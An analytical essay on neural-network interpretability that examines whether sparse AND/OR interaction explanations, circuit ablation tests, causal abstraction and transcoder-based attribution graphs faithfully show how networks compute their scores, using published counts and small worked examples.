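The two claims use the word "order" differently. As Ren, Gao and colleagues note, the earlier work used another quantity, the multi-order interaction. This measures how much more two variables add together than separately when m other variables are visible, averaged over all choices of those m variables. Its order is m, whereas the order in the theorem is the number of variables in the interaction itself.

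A simple interaction can count as complex on the older measure. Ren, Gao and colleagues prove that the joint effect of two variables in a given context is the sum of the AND effects of all sets made up of both variables and any number of the other visible variables. Suppose two of ten patches have an AND effect of 1, and each of the other eight forms a three-patch interaction with them that has an AND effect of −0.25. When m of those eight are visible, the older measure is 1 − 0.25m, which is 1 with none visible, 0 with four and −1 with all eight. The pair seems to interact strongly at the lowest and highest orders and not at all in the middle, even though no interaction involves more than three patches.

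The earlier finding is therefore compatible with the first condition but doesn't support it. More direct evidence comes from the three language models, in which interactions among many words had average effects close to zero. To compare their limit with real counts, Ren, Gao and colleagues set M to 9 for inputs of ten variables. The condition then excluded only one of the 1,024 sets, the one containing all ten variables.

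### How many interactions do trained networks have?

To study whether networks encode symbolic concepts, Li and Zhang counted interactions in various trained networks. The tasks included judging tic-tac-toe positions, locating a person from wifi signals, recognising the digit 3, detecting glasses on faces and classifying 3D shapes. They called an interaction salient if its effect exceeded 5% of the largest effect for that input, and found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input. For 3D shapes, the variables were eight to ten labelled parts, such as a motorbike's seat and front wheel. Eight parts form 256 sets and ten form 1,024, so 20 to 80 interactions would be between 2% and 31% of the possible sets.

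Ren, Gao and colleagues then tested three language models on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a collection of passages for question answering. They had each model predict the next word, and masked ten meaningful words while leaving the rest of the text in place. They used the same 5% threshold and counted only AND effects.

| Model | Sentences that met condition 2 | Salient interactions in those | In the others |
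|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 43 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 80 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 66 |

Sentences that broke the second condition had more interactions in all three models, as expected from the theorem, but still averaged fewer than 100. The theorem's limits, which ranged from 184 to 293, were much higher than the actual counts. The counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT-1.3B. The researchers left out sentences on which a model was not confident or for which it predicted a word such as "the", so the figures describe clear predictions better than doubtful ones.

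In a later study, Ren, Zheng and colleagues call the three conditions "difficult to examine in real DNNs". The second and third are fairly easy to check by averaging the score over a sample of masked inputs, as Ren, Gao and colleagues point out, but the first isn't. Ren, Zheng and colleagues measured sparsity directly by masking ten components of a middle layer instead of parts of the input, which gives 2,048 AND and OR effects. They added the effects, starting with the largest, and recorded how many it took to come within 10% of the score.

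| Network | Data | Share of effects needed | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | film-review sentences | 0.3% | 6 |
| CNN | film-review sentences | 0.4% | 8 |
| ResNet-20 | two sets of images | 0.5%, 0.9% | 10, 18 |
| PointNet | 3D shapes | 1.7% | 35 |
| VGG-11 | two sets of images | 3.0%, 6.3% | 61, 129 |
| Five-layer network | three tables of data | 3.0%, 3.8%, 6.7% | 61, 78, 137 |
| Eight-layer network | three tables of data | 7.7%, 19.6%, 30.9% | 158, 401, 633 |

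An explanation with six effects is much easier to read than one with 633. Oddly, the worst results come from plain networks on tables of data, which look like the simplest cases. The measure is also more lenient than universal matching, because the 10% error applies only to the score with nothing masked. A few large effects could add up to roughly the right total without matching the scores on masked versions. Ren, Zheng and colleagues also tested masked versions of one example each for a five-layer network, ResNet-20 and the CNN, and the 60 largest effects came close to the scores on almost all of them.

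Masking parts of the input directly gave less sparse results. For images, each picture was cut into 49 or 64 patches, and twelve were chosen at random. The good figures in the table are therefore partly due to using internal components instead of patches. Unlike a patch, a component needs further explanation before a reader can know what it represents.

The most recent counts come from *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which compared language models from several families, including Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma. It reports 50 to 150 interactions per prompt, again with ten words as variables. That is 2% to 7% of the 2,046 possible AND and OR effects, but also five to fifteen effects per word, which is a lot to read to understand the prediction of one more word.

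### How much of the sparsity comes from the method?

For ten variables, an explanation with both AND and OR effects has about twice as many effects as there are scores, and researchers choose the split with the lowest total size. With the baseline score set aside, there are 1,023 equations and 2,046 unknown effects. By a standard result, the lowest total can always be reached with no more than 1,023 non-zero effects, so this choice alone can make at least half of the effects zero for any scores, even random ones. That is a substantial contribution from the method, but the counts in language models are far below 1,023. Ren, Gao and colleagues didn't use OR effects in their counts, so the choice of split can't have produced their averages of 29 to 80.

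They allowed each score to move by up to 4% of the gap between the full and fully masked inputs to remove noise, while Lou and colleagues allowed 1%. Such adjustments remove small effects, and many of those that remain fall below the 5% threshold. But these steps couldn't make random scores look like a trained network's, because most of the random scores' AND effects would still exceed the threshold.

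Random scores are a weak baseline, though. A score that just adds up a weight for each of ten words has only ten effects, whether or not the weights make sense. Ren, Gao and colleagues attribute sparsity to the need for smooth behaviour on masked inputs, not to the network's architecture. Sparse interactions are good evidence that a score varies smoothly under masking, but a network can vary smoothly without having learned anything people would call a concept.

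Li and Zhang recoloured photographs so that all the birds were blue and all the backgrounds red, then trained three networks to tell the birds from the backgrounds. Interactions among several patches were generally weaker than in networks trained on the original pictures, because the networks could use colour alone as a shortcut. The resulting simple explanation counts in favour of the method, since a faithful account of a simple network should be simple.

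The number of interactions also depends on the choice of variables. Treating a motorbike's front wheel as one variable merges every interaction among the points inside it into a single effect, and dividing the wheel in two could reveal some of those interactions. Ren, Gao and colleagues tested one version of this concern by enlarging the regions in pictures of the digit 3 from 3 × 3 pixels to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, and saw no clear change in sparsity. They didn't increase the number of regions until the list of interactions became unmanageable. In the language models, all the words outside the chosen ten stayed visible, so the count left out interactions that depend on masking them.

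The choice of split can also change which effects appear in the explanation, which is a more serious problem than flattering counts. The previous section gave two accounts of "not good" with the same total size, and Chen and colleagues found that this ambiguity affects real networks too. They explained the same BERT model's output on the same sentence twice, starting the search for a split from different values. Only 21% of the 100 largest AND effects and 100 largest OR effects were the same in both runs.

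The total size of the effects is a convex function of the split, so any local minimum is also a global one. For the two results that Chen and colleagues describe as separate local minima, this means that either both searches reached equally good solutions, as with "not good", or at least one stopped too early. A longer search would fix only the second problem. In either case, most of the interactions in one list were missing from the other. Both lists were about equally sparse and both matched the network, so we can't use sparsity to decide which one shows the network's patterns.

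### Do the same interactions appear elsewhere?

If a network has learned that a light, a front wheel and a frame together make a motorbike, the same interaction should appear in many motorbikes. Li and Zhang tested this by making a dictionary of the interactions that were most often salient in a category. A dictionary of 30 to 100 interactions covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient interactions in a typical input. They also measured how consistently each interaction pushed the score in the same direction. The average was usually above 0.8, where 0.5 means that an interaction raised the category's score as often as it lowered it.

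These results depend on variables that correspond across inputs. People can label the front wheel in every motorbike image, but the fourth random patch in one photograph does not correspond to the fourth in another. In some cases, the inputs were also alike. For tic-tac-toe, Li and Zhang used only positions that shared the same winning line, so it is not surprising that the interactions recurred.

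Ren, Gao and colleagues suggest that recurrence follows from sparsity, because a network with different interactions for each input would have to encode an enormous number of patterns in total. But the network may encode that many, since the theorem limits only how many interactions one input has, not the total over a million inputs. Recurrence therefore needs separate evidence.

Li and Zhang trained pairs of networks on the same task, sometimes with different architectures, and measured the share of one network's salient interactions that the other also had. It was between 0.5 and 0.95, and highest for the largest effects, compared with less than 0.05 for randomly chosen sets. This is the strongest evidence that the interactions reflect something beyond a single network, but the random comparison makes it look a little too strong. About two thirds of the possible subsets of ten variables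 have four to six members. If both networks mainly use sets of one to three, they will overlap more than random sets do even when they have learned different things. A fairer comparison would draw random sets of the same sizes as the networks' interactions.

Chen and colleagues don't consider interactions faithful primitives unless they recur in other networks trained for the same task, even if they are sparse and match the scores. They therefore choose the splits for several networks together and favour shared interactions. They report that this significantly increased the overlap between the networks' interactions. But a method that favours shared interactions will find more of them, and these needn't be the most faithful account of any particular network. Two networks can solve the same task differently, and a faithful explanation has to show where they differ.

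Lou and colleagues measured sharing without building it into the search. They gave pairs of language models the same prompts, 20 about finance and 20 from Wikipedia, and called an interaction shared if both models had it with the same sign on the same prompt. On average, each model shared between 2 and 22 interactions with its partners and had 58 to 78 that it didn't share. Two models that each had 80 of the 2,046 possible interactions at random would have about three in common, half of them with the same sign. So an average of 2 is about what chance would produce, while 22 is far more.

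The shared interactions involved fewer words and had larger effects than the others. To measure how much of the score the shared interactions explained, Lou and colleagues took the absolute value of each group's net contribution, then divided the shared group's value by the sum of the two. The result was 61% to 77% for pairs of more advanced models, including pairs from different families. It was lower for older models, such as BERT and Falcon-7B.

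The measure lets positive and negative effects cancel before it counts them. Suppose the shared interactions add 3 to the score, while the others add 10 and subtract 9. The measure then gives the shared interactions a share of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, although the others' effects are more than six times as large in total absolute size. Lou and colleagues found this kind of cancellation among the unshared interactions, which they interpret as noise. They may be right, but the theorem's limit on the number of interactions becomes loose when effects cancel. An effect that cancels on the full prompt can also matter once a word is masked, and the purpose of using interactions was to explain the scores of masked prompts.

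There are two other reasons for caution. First, for each pair of models, Lou and colleagues explained a next word that both considered likely, which favours agreement, and advanced models probably agree on the next word more often anyway. Second, two searches on the same BERT model agreed on only 21% of the largest effects, which is close to the 28% overlap between two different models that shared 22 of 80 interactions. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from the search for a split.

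### What it costs to find the interactions

Lou and colleagues needed 1,024 runs of the model for each prompt, followed by 30 to 60 seconds of computation to choose the split. This is practical for ten words but not for thirty, and many prompts have thousands. The amount of computation kept them from testing larger models and from comparing every pair of the models they had.

If only a few interactions matter, we should be able to find them without computing all the others. Kang and colleagues, who work outside the Shanghai school, developed the Sparse Möbius Transform to do this. The Möbius transform is the formula that turns scores into AND effects. As Lou and colleagues describe it, the sparse version takes on the order of n × K × log n steps for n words when only K interactions are important. For thirty words and 100 interactions, that is about 15,000 steps instead of a billion, if the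 constant factors are small. Two later methods, also from outside the school, are meant for language models. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) looks for the important interactions in long texts. ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs by fitting a substitute model that needs little compute to the original's behaviour around one input, then searching the substitute.

These methods work only if K is small, so if they reproduced a model's scores on masked texts not used in the search, that would be independent evidence that a few interactions are enough for long inputs. The substitute model in ProxySPEX would need a separate check, because it could match the scores it was fitted to but be wrong about others.

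Zhou and colleagues remark that most applications are not sparse and low-degree enough for fast computation, where "low-degree" means that interactions involve few variables. This seems to conflict with a theorem whose conditions the school describes as common. The two claims could both be true, since a list of 100 effects may be short enough for a patient reader but still include interactions that involve too many variables for a fast method to find.

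The published counts come from inputs with at most about twelve variables, where very different growth rates can give similar counts. With ten variables, there would be 100 interactions if the number grows as n², where n is the number of variables, and about 102 if it is always a tenth of all possible sets. With twenty variables, the counts would be 400 and more than 100,000. The theorem supports n² growth, but only if p, δ and η stay moderate as inputs get longer. Counting the interactions at sixteen and twenty variables, which would take about 65,000 and a million runs per input, could show which rule real networks follow.

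## Does matching the score show how the network computes it?

A short list of interactions that reproduces a network's score may still describe a different calculation from the one the network performs. Ren and colleagues raise this objection against older surrogate models, which are simpler models that researchers fit to a network's outputs. A list of interactions is also a surrogate, and Zhou and colleagues call it a "surrogate logical model", so the objection applies to it too unless it differs from the older surrogates in some relevant way.

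The school answers that interactions match the network's score on all 2^n masked inputs, that a few of them are enough, and that many of them also appear in other inputs and other networks. Zhou and colleagues write that these properties "guarantee" that interactions can count as patterns the network encodes. In one of their examples, a language model is given "Einstein's Theory of General Relativity proposes that gravity is the warping of" and predicts "space". They find an AND interaction among "Einstein's", "the", "warping" and "of", and say the model uses it to generate "space".

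The same article concedes at the end that the network need not physically contain this logic. It adds that training does not necessarily push a network towards this logic, and that the network encodes "a much more complex function". On this view, we can say that the model behaves on masked prompts *as if* it used the interaction among the four words, but whether it actually uses that interaction is a separate question.

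### Two functions with the same interactions

An explanation can match the score without showing how the network computes it, as a small example illustrates. Let x1 be the visibility of the hospital's marker on a chest scan, from 0 to 1, and x2 the cloudiness of a patch of lung. One network computes max(x1, x2), the larger of the two. Another computes x1 + x2 − x1·x2.

| x1 | x2 | max(x1, x2) | x1 + x2 − x1·x2 |
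|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If the scan has both signs at full strength and masking sets a sign to 0, the first four rows cover every possible masked input. The two networks agree on these rows, so they have the same interactions, a single OR effect of 1. But on a scan with a faded marker and a faint cloud, the first network gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.75. A hospital that sends every patient with a score above 0.6 to a specialist would send this patient if it used the second network, but not if it used the first.

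The properties that Zhou and colleagues rely on can't distinguish the two networks. Both explanations match the network's score on all four masked inputs, and both consist of one effect. Transferability is even misleading here. If two laboratories trained these networks for the same task, the shared OR effect would count as evidence of a real pattern, although one network uses only the stronger sign and the other combines the two.

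Testing half-masked scans would expose this difference, because it is a difference in behaviour. Some differences in mechanism never appear in the score at all. Let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and consider two ways of computing the maximum:

- Network A: x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1)
- Network B: x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Networks A and B give the same score on every input. Each has one hidden unit, which computes the ReLU. On a scan with a cloudy patch and no marker, x1 is 0 and x2 is 1. For this scan, switching off the hidden unit lowers network A's score from 1 to 0 but leaves network B's score at 1. An engineer can tell the networks apart only by examining or intervening on their internals.

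The Shanghai school has studied some of what happens inside the network. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to predict the label from an intermediate layer's values, then computed interactions from the classifier's output. They report that in most networks the early and middle layers pick up the whole network's final interactions, along with many redundant ones, which the later layers remove.

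This shows roughly where information becomes available, which the final score can't show. But the interactions belong to a classifier that the researchers attached, and the network's later layers may not use the same information. For example, if a layer encoded which hospital took a scan, the classifier could use that information even if the later layers didn't. To find out whether the network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens to the output.

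### Removing everything outside a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, mostly describes a network's behaviour with circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is thought to perform some task. Another option is a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes how Giles and Omlin used this approach in the 1990s. They grouped the internal states of networks that read a sentence in sequence, and modelled the networks' decisions as an automaton.

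The best-studied circuit in a language model is one that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 in 2023. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". To test whether the circuit accounts for this, they kept its components running and replaced the activations of all the others, an operation called ablation. They then compared how strongly the model still preferred the right name:

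faithfulness = 100 × [F(Mary) − F(John)] / [M(Mary) − M(John)]

Here M is the full model's raw score for a name and F is the score after the ablation. At 100%, the circuit scores Mary above John by as much as the full model does. A negative value means the circuit scores John higher.

Wang and colleagues replaced each activation with its average over sentences that contain three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average keeps what these sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes information about which name occurs twice. The circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference.

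Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the result, and one version had a median well over 100%. This worried them because that version best fits the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who had specified the circuit as a set of connections. Taking the replacement activations from a single three-name sentence instead of an average tended to lower the result. So did ablating at every word instead of only outside the positions specified in the circuit. Depending on how these choices were combined, the result for the same circuit ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

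The measured match between circuit and model also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one sentence and 0.5 points above it on another, while the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages for the two sentences, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Miller and colleagues found a difference in the same direction on the real circuit. They also found that the percentages varied widely from sentence to sentence, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the full model's gap was close to zero. A circuit that matches the model on average may therefore be wrong about many individual sentences, which is a problem when explaining the output score for one sentence.

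Measurement error does not explain all of these disagreements, as Miller and colleagues show with a tiny transformer. Its algorithm is known because a compiler produced its weights directly from a short program, without training. The model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only each character's position to a later component. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, but replacing it with zeros removes the position information and breaks the model.

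Whether the connection belongs to the circuit thus depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task. Earlier researchers treated the circuit needed when activations are replaced with zeros as the right answer. They then tested three automatic search methods that instead used activations from other inputs as replacements, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues used the circuit needed under the same kind of replacement as the search methods and had all three methods search over connections. Each then recovered the circuit perfectly.

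Researchers who mask patches of a photograph must choose a baseline value to replace the pixels. Researchers who ablate parts of a network must make the same choice for activations, where it is harder to judge what would count as "absent". Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier works and found that no two used the same procedure. They ask researchers to state exactly which task a circuit should perform and how the rest of the network was ablated. With those details, a result of 87% is meaningful, but only for that kind of ablation.

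The test also still uses the output as its standard. Although the intervention happens inside the network, a circuit passes if it preserves the final preference between two names, so it could pass without showing what each of its parts does.

### How many circuits pass the test?

A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour may not show how the network computes it, because other circuits may reproduce it too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested every possible circuit in some small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Run by themselves, 85 of its circuits gave the right answer every time.

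They then tried to interpret each circuit as a combination of logic gates by dividing each neuron's activations into "0" and "1". They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

An invented example shows how one circuit can be read as several algorithms. Two neurons compute p = 2·x1 + x2 and q = x1 + 2·x2, and the output is |p − q|. When each input is 0 or 1, the output is the XOR of x1 and x2. We can read p > 0 as "at least one input is 1" and q > 2 as "both inputs are 1", which makes the algorithm "at least one but not both". We can also read p > 1 as "x1 is 1" and q > 1 as "x2 is 1", which makes the algorithm "the two inputs differ". Both readings fit the neurons on all four input combinations.

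When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they skipped the larger circuits to keep the search manageable. No network had exactly one interpretation. Preferring the simplest one didn't settle which to choose, and they doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

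Some of this abundance comes from the test. A circuit counted as perfect if it got the right answer when run alone, so its raw score could differ from the full network's. The test also checks only that the circuit is *sufficient*. If a network averaged two complete copies of the XOR calculation, each copy would pass alone, but a correct explanation would have to include both. Méloux and colleagues mention stricter criteria, which require showing that the omitted parts make no difference. These should rule out some of the 85 circuits, but they wouldn't show which of the two readings of p and q is correct.

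It is unclear how far the result extends to large networks. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, and language models learn far more than four tasks. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone, so any working circuit for the earlier layers could continue in at least that many ways. Those last layers had at most three neurons each, so the count is weak evidence about wide layers. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

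### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction is a harder test than ablation. A researcher proposes an algorithm, claims that an internal state of the network holds one of the algorithm's variables, and checks whether changing that state has the same effects as changing the variable.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applies this to sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was introduced first or second, then outputs the other person. The researchers test it with activation patching, as Yeo and colleagues did. They run the network on this sentence, but replace the state that supposedly holds the variable with the corresponding state from a sentence where the giver was introduced first. The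 network should then answer "Kristi", as the algorithm does when its variable changes from "second" to "first".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. A swap can rule out interpretations that fit every ordinary input. In the network that computes |p − q|, the input (0, 1) gives p = 1 and q = 2. Replacing p with 2, its value for the input (1, 0), changes the output from 1 to 0. The reading "at least one but not both" fails here because it predicts no change, since both (0, 1) and (1, 0) contain a 1. A different swap rules out the other reading. Copying p = 1 from (0, 1) into (0, 0) gives an output of 1, but that reading predicts no change because x1 is 0 in both inputs.

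Yet this stricter test didn't produce a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues tried just two candidate algorithms on their small XOR network and found 159 ways of locating them that passed every swap, including at least one for each algorithm. In their wider set of networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one way that passed.

In larger networks, a variable is rarely confined to a few neurons, so researchers train an alignment map that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, in which one block is supposed to hold the variable. They swap that block and convert the result back into activations. Most studies restrict the map to linear functions, such as rotations, based on the hypothesis that networks store information linearly. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't include this restriction, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without it.

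With an unrestricted map, every algorithm for a task provably passes the test on every network that solves the task, under some further assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. No two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer, and every answer must be reachable from some state of each layer. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

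Roughly, the map can then work like a lookup table. Because the activations identify the input, the map can compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires, so the map carries out the algorithm and the network only has to output the result.

The abstract states that any network can be mapped to any algorithm, but the theorem assumes that the network performs the task. In the experiments, algorithms matched networks even when this assumption failed. With a flexible enough map, the algorithm for Juana and Kristi reached 100% accuracy on language models with *random* weights, which could not do the task at all. It also aligned with two small models that had finished training without learning the task. Perfect agreement is uninformative when the explanation has enough freedom to agree with anything,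 and universal matching, which holds even for dice rolls, has the same weakness.

Two results suggest that causal abstraction can still be informative. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for the linear hypothesis, but say they can't justify the inference formally. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task.

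The more promising sign is that a flexible map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. A map that had found where the model represents the giver should work whatever the giver's name is. Requiring an explanation to hold for new names would therefore have ruled out this map, without any assumption about how networks store information.

### Replacing part of the network

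Another approach is to build a more readable copy of the network and explain the copy. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) presents such a method for language models, which contain layers called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) that process the activations at each word separately. The researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, to produce the same outputs from a small number of active features. A feature is a pattern that ideally has a recognisable meaning, and one feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. The original model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs is called the replacement model.

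For a single prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, which traces how the words of the prompt activate features, how those features affect later ones, and how the last features raise or lower the score of the next word. To keep these effects additive, they fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The graph can therefore show the effects of the model's attention to "Einstein's", but not why the model attended to it.

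According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement with the largest transcoder matched the original model's most likely next word on only 50% of prompts. To explain a given prompt despite this mismatch, the graph includes error terms for the part of each MLP's output that the features failed to reproduce. The documentation of an open-source tool for the method, PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists these errors as causes in the graph, alongside the features and the input words.

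Adding back exactly what the copy misses, as error terms, makes it match the original on that prompt, so the exact match is again true by construction. A transcoder with meaningless features would match too, with larger errors. The graph can explain only the part of the score that reaches the output through features, because error terms have no interpretation. If most of the score for "space" came through error terms, the graph would match the score but leave most of it unexplained.

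A replacement can closely match the network's outputs without computing them the same way. Suppose a network that reads lung scans has one unit that responds to the marker and another that responds to cloudy lungs, and the two signs nearly always appear together in the training scans. A replacement trained to use as few features as possible could merge the two signs into one feature. It would reproduce the outputs on nearly every scan, but its graph would show one cause where the network has two. On a cloudy scan without a marker, the merged feature might switch off completely, whereas the network would lose only the marker's contribution.

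The tool lets researchers look for such faults by intervening on the original model. They set a feature to a new value and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. A correct prediction is much better evidence than the fit, because the transcoder's training doesn't guarantee it. However, this evidence covers only the interventions that somebody has tried.

Interventions can mislead as well. According to Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues warned of "interpretability illusions", in which a change to the network's state produces the expected output by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that an explanation found in this way still lets people predict and control the network. That reply is fair if the aim is prediction and control, but the explanation is still wrong about which pathway the network normally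 uses.

### Does an explanation of the score need the mechanism?

One can accept all these results and still conclude that the Shanghai school was right to explain only the score. The school wants to know why the network gave this picture 2.2, and what the score would have been without the snout or the ears. The interactions account for the score under every combination of masked patches. On this view, even if a dozen descriptions of the network's internal computation fit equally well, explaining the score doesn't require choosing among them.

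Méloux and colleagues give a comparable case from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Méloux and colleagues also describe a pragmatic view that an explanation must be useful for prediction or control but need not be the only one. On this view, the concession by Zhou and colleagues is not a problem for them, provided they claim only equivalence on masked inputs.

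Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, in which its steps also match the network's internal steps. Explanatory faithfulness requires an explanation to closely predict the network's activations at each layer over some range of inputs. A list of interactions predicts no activations, so it can't be faithful in this sense, however well it matches the score.

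Their reason is that they want to explain how a network generalises. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned some structure, and they think researchers can extract an explanation of its behaviour from its internal computation. For the functions in the table above, for example, someone who knew that a network takes the larger of two signs could predict 0.5 for the faint scan, but someone who knew only the OR effect could not.

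It is hard to say what counts as the internal process. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the goal of a computation, its algorithm, and its physical implementation, three levels of description they borrow from the neuroscientist David Marr. We already know a neural network's implementation completely, down to every multiplication, but it is useless as an explanation, so they want explanations to describe the algorithm. But to check an algorithm against the activations, researchers need a way to translate one into the other, and Sutter and colleagues showed that any algorithm for the task fits if the translation is unrestricted enough.

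Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation. That could be true even though Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations that pass the usual tests, because the tests may be too weak to pick out the ideal one. At present, though, the available tests can't identify the mechanism with certainty, even in a network with six hidden neurons.

An explanation of how the network computes its score may not exist in a form that people can use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms a network learns, and they accept that some networks may rely on memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb. For such a network, an account of how the score changes under masking might be the best explanation available.

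Neither side is right for every purpose, because people use explanations for different things. A hospital that wants to know whether a network will give lower scores to scans without a marker can cover the marker and check, and it would get the same result with networks A and B. An engineer who wants to shrink the network by deleting the hidden unit has to know which of the two she has. On a cloudy scan without a marker, the deletion reduces the score to zero in network A but does no harm in network B.

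## What can be explained once the score has been explained?

If explaining the output score is the first challenge, meeting it should make later ones easier. Zhou and colleagues hope to go on to explain why a network does well on new inputs, why tiny malicious changes can mislead it, and how it changes during training. They also argue that the more of these phenomena interactions explain, the more likely interactions are to be the right basis for explaining a network.

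The score is a sum of interaction effects, so a network should generalise well if the interactions it uses on training data also appear on test data with the same effects. *Technical Report* (2025) gives the example of an interaction between red features and a long beak, which would raise the score for "flamingo" in new photographs too. It concludes that the generalisation of interactions "determines" that of the whole network. This is too strong, because accuracy depends only on the total. A network could recognise a new flamingo from its legs and the water around them, even if that interaction was rare in training. Experiments can test whether shared interactions and accuracy go together in practice.

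### Two phases of training

Zhang and colleagues trained LeNet, AlexNet and three VGG networks on images, two small BERT models on film-review sentences, and DGCNN on 3D shapes. At several points in training, they chose ten variables per input, computed the AND and OR interactions, and added up the sizes of the salient effects at each order. For images, they masked patches of an early layer's output instead of the picture. Ren and colleagues repeated the measurements and rescaled the totals at each point, because scores grow during training. Their curves therefore show which orders dominate at a given time, but not whether an effect grew in absolute terms.

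Both teams found the same sequence. Before training, medium-sized sets dominate, so a plot of strength against order is shaped like a spindle. In the first phase, the medium and large sets fade until mostly small ones remain. In the second phase, the network learns progressively larger sets.

The second phase begins at about the time the gap between test loss and training loss starts to grow, a common sign of over-fitting. Test accuracy keeps rising for a while after that, so Zhang and colleagues think the network learns useful and over-fitted patterns at the same time.

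The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because they defined the second phase as starting when the gap between the losses began to grow. A stricter test would be to choose the boundary from the interactions alone and then compare it with the gap. Still, in most of the networks, low-order interactions dominated just before the second phase began, which the definition did not guarantee.

The spindle at the start appears without any learning. Ten variables form 10 sets of one, 45 pairs, 252 sets of five and one set of ten. If every effect is a random number of the same typical size, the total at each order is proportional to the number of sets of that size. Zhang and colleagues derive the spindle from this assumption.

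### A regression that reproduces the second phase

Ren and colleagues instead assume that each score contains an independent error of variance σ². An AND interaction of order k combines 2^k scores, so its error has variance 2^k × σ². The standard deviation, or typical size, of that error is 2σ for a pair and 16σ for a set of eight. On this assumption the initial spindle would peak at six variables instead of five, so the two proofs are not quite consistent, though both predict a spindle.

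They then model training as a regression. The target is the finished network's score y(S) on every masked input, where S is the set of visible variables. At an earlier stage, noise in the network's weights disturbs each interaction, and the network learns the effects w(T) that match the target best despite that noise. Averaging over the noise, this means minimising

average over S of [y(S) − Σ w(T)]² + σ² × Σ 2^|T| × w(T)²

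The first sum runs over the sets T contained in S, and the second over all sets. The second term penalizes large effects, and the penalty doubles with every variable added to a set. As training proceeds, σ² falls and the penalty weakens.

A small invented case shows the result. Suppose a finished network has two input variables and a baseline score of 0. Each variable has an effect of 1, and so does the pair. Solving the regression gives:

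| Noise σ² | Effect of each variable | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The single variables start out more than twice as strong as the pair, but the pair catches up as the noise falls. Ren and colleagues generalize this to any number of variables and confirm it numerically.

They report that the model closely matches the distribution over orders in real networks throughout the second phase. But they took the target effects from the finished network, and at each point in training they chose the σ² that gave the best match. Reproducing the relative strengths of ten orders with one adjustable number is a modest success. The model doesn't explain why the finished network has high-order interactions, which is what an account of over-fitting most needs to explain. As they acknowledge, the target probably includes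 over-fitted patterns. It would be more convincing to determine how σ² changes over training in one network and use that to predict another.

### Do large interactions carry over to test data?

To compare training and test data, Zhang and colleagues averaged each interaction's effect over the images of a category, separately for each kind of data. They kept positive and negative effects apart and computed the Jaccard similarity for each order:

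similarity = Σ min(training, test) / Σ max(training, test)

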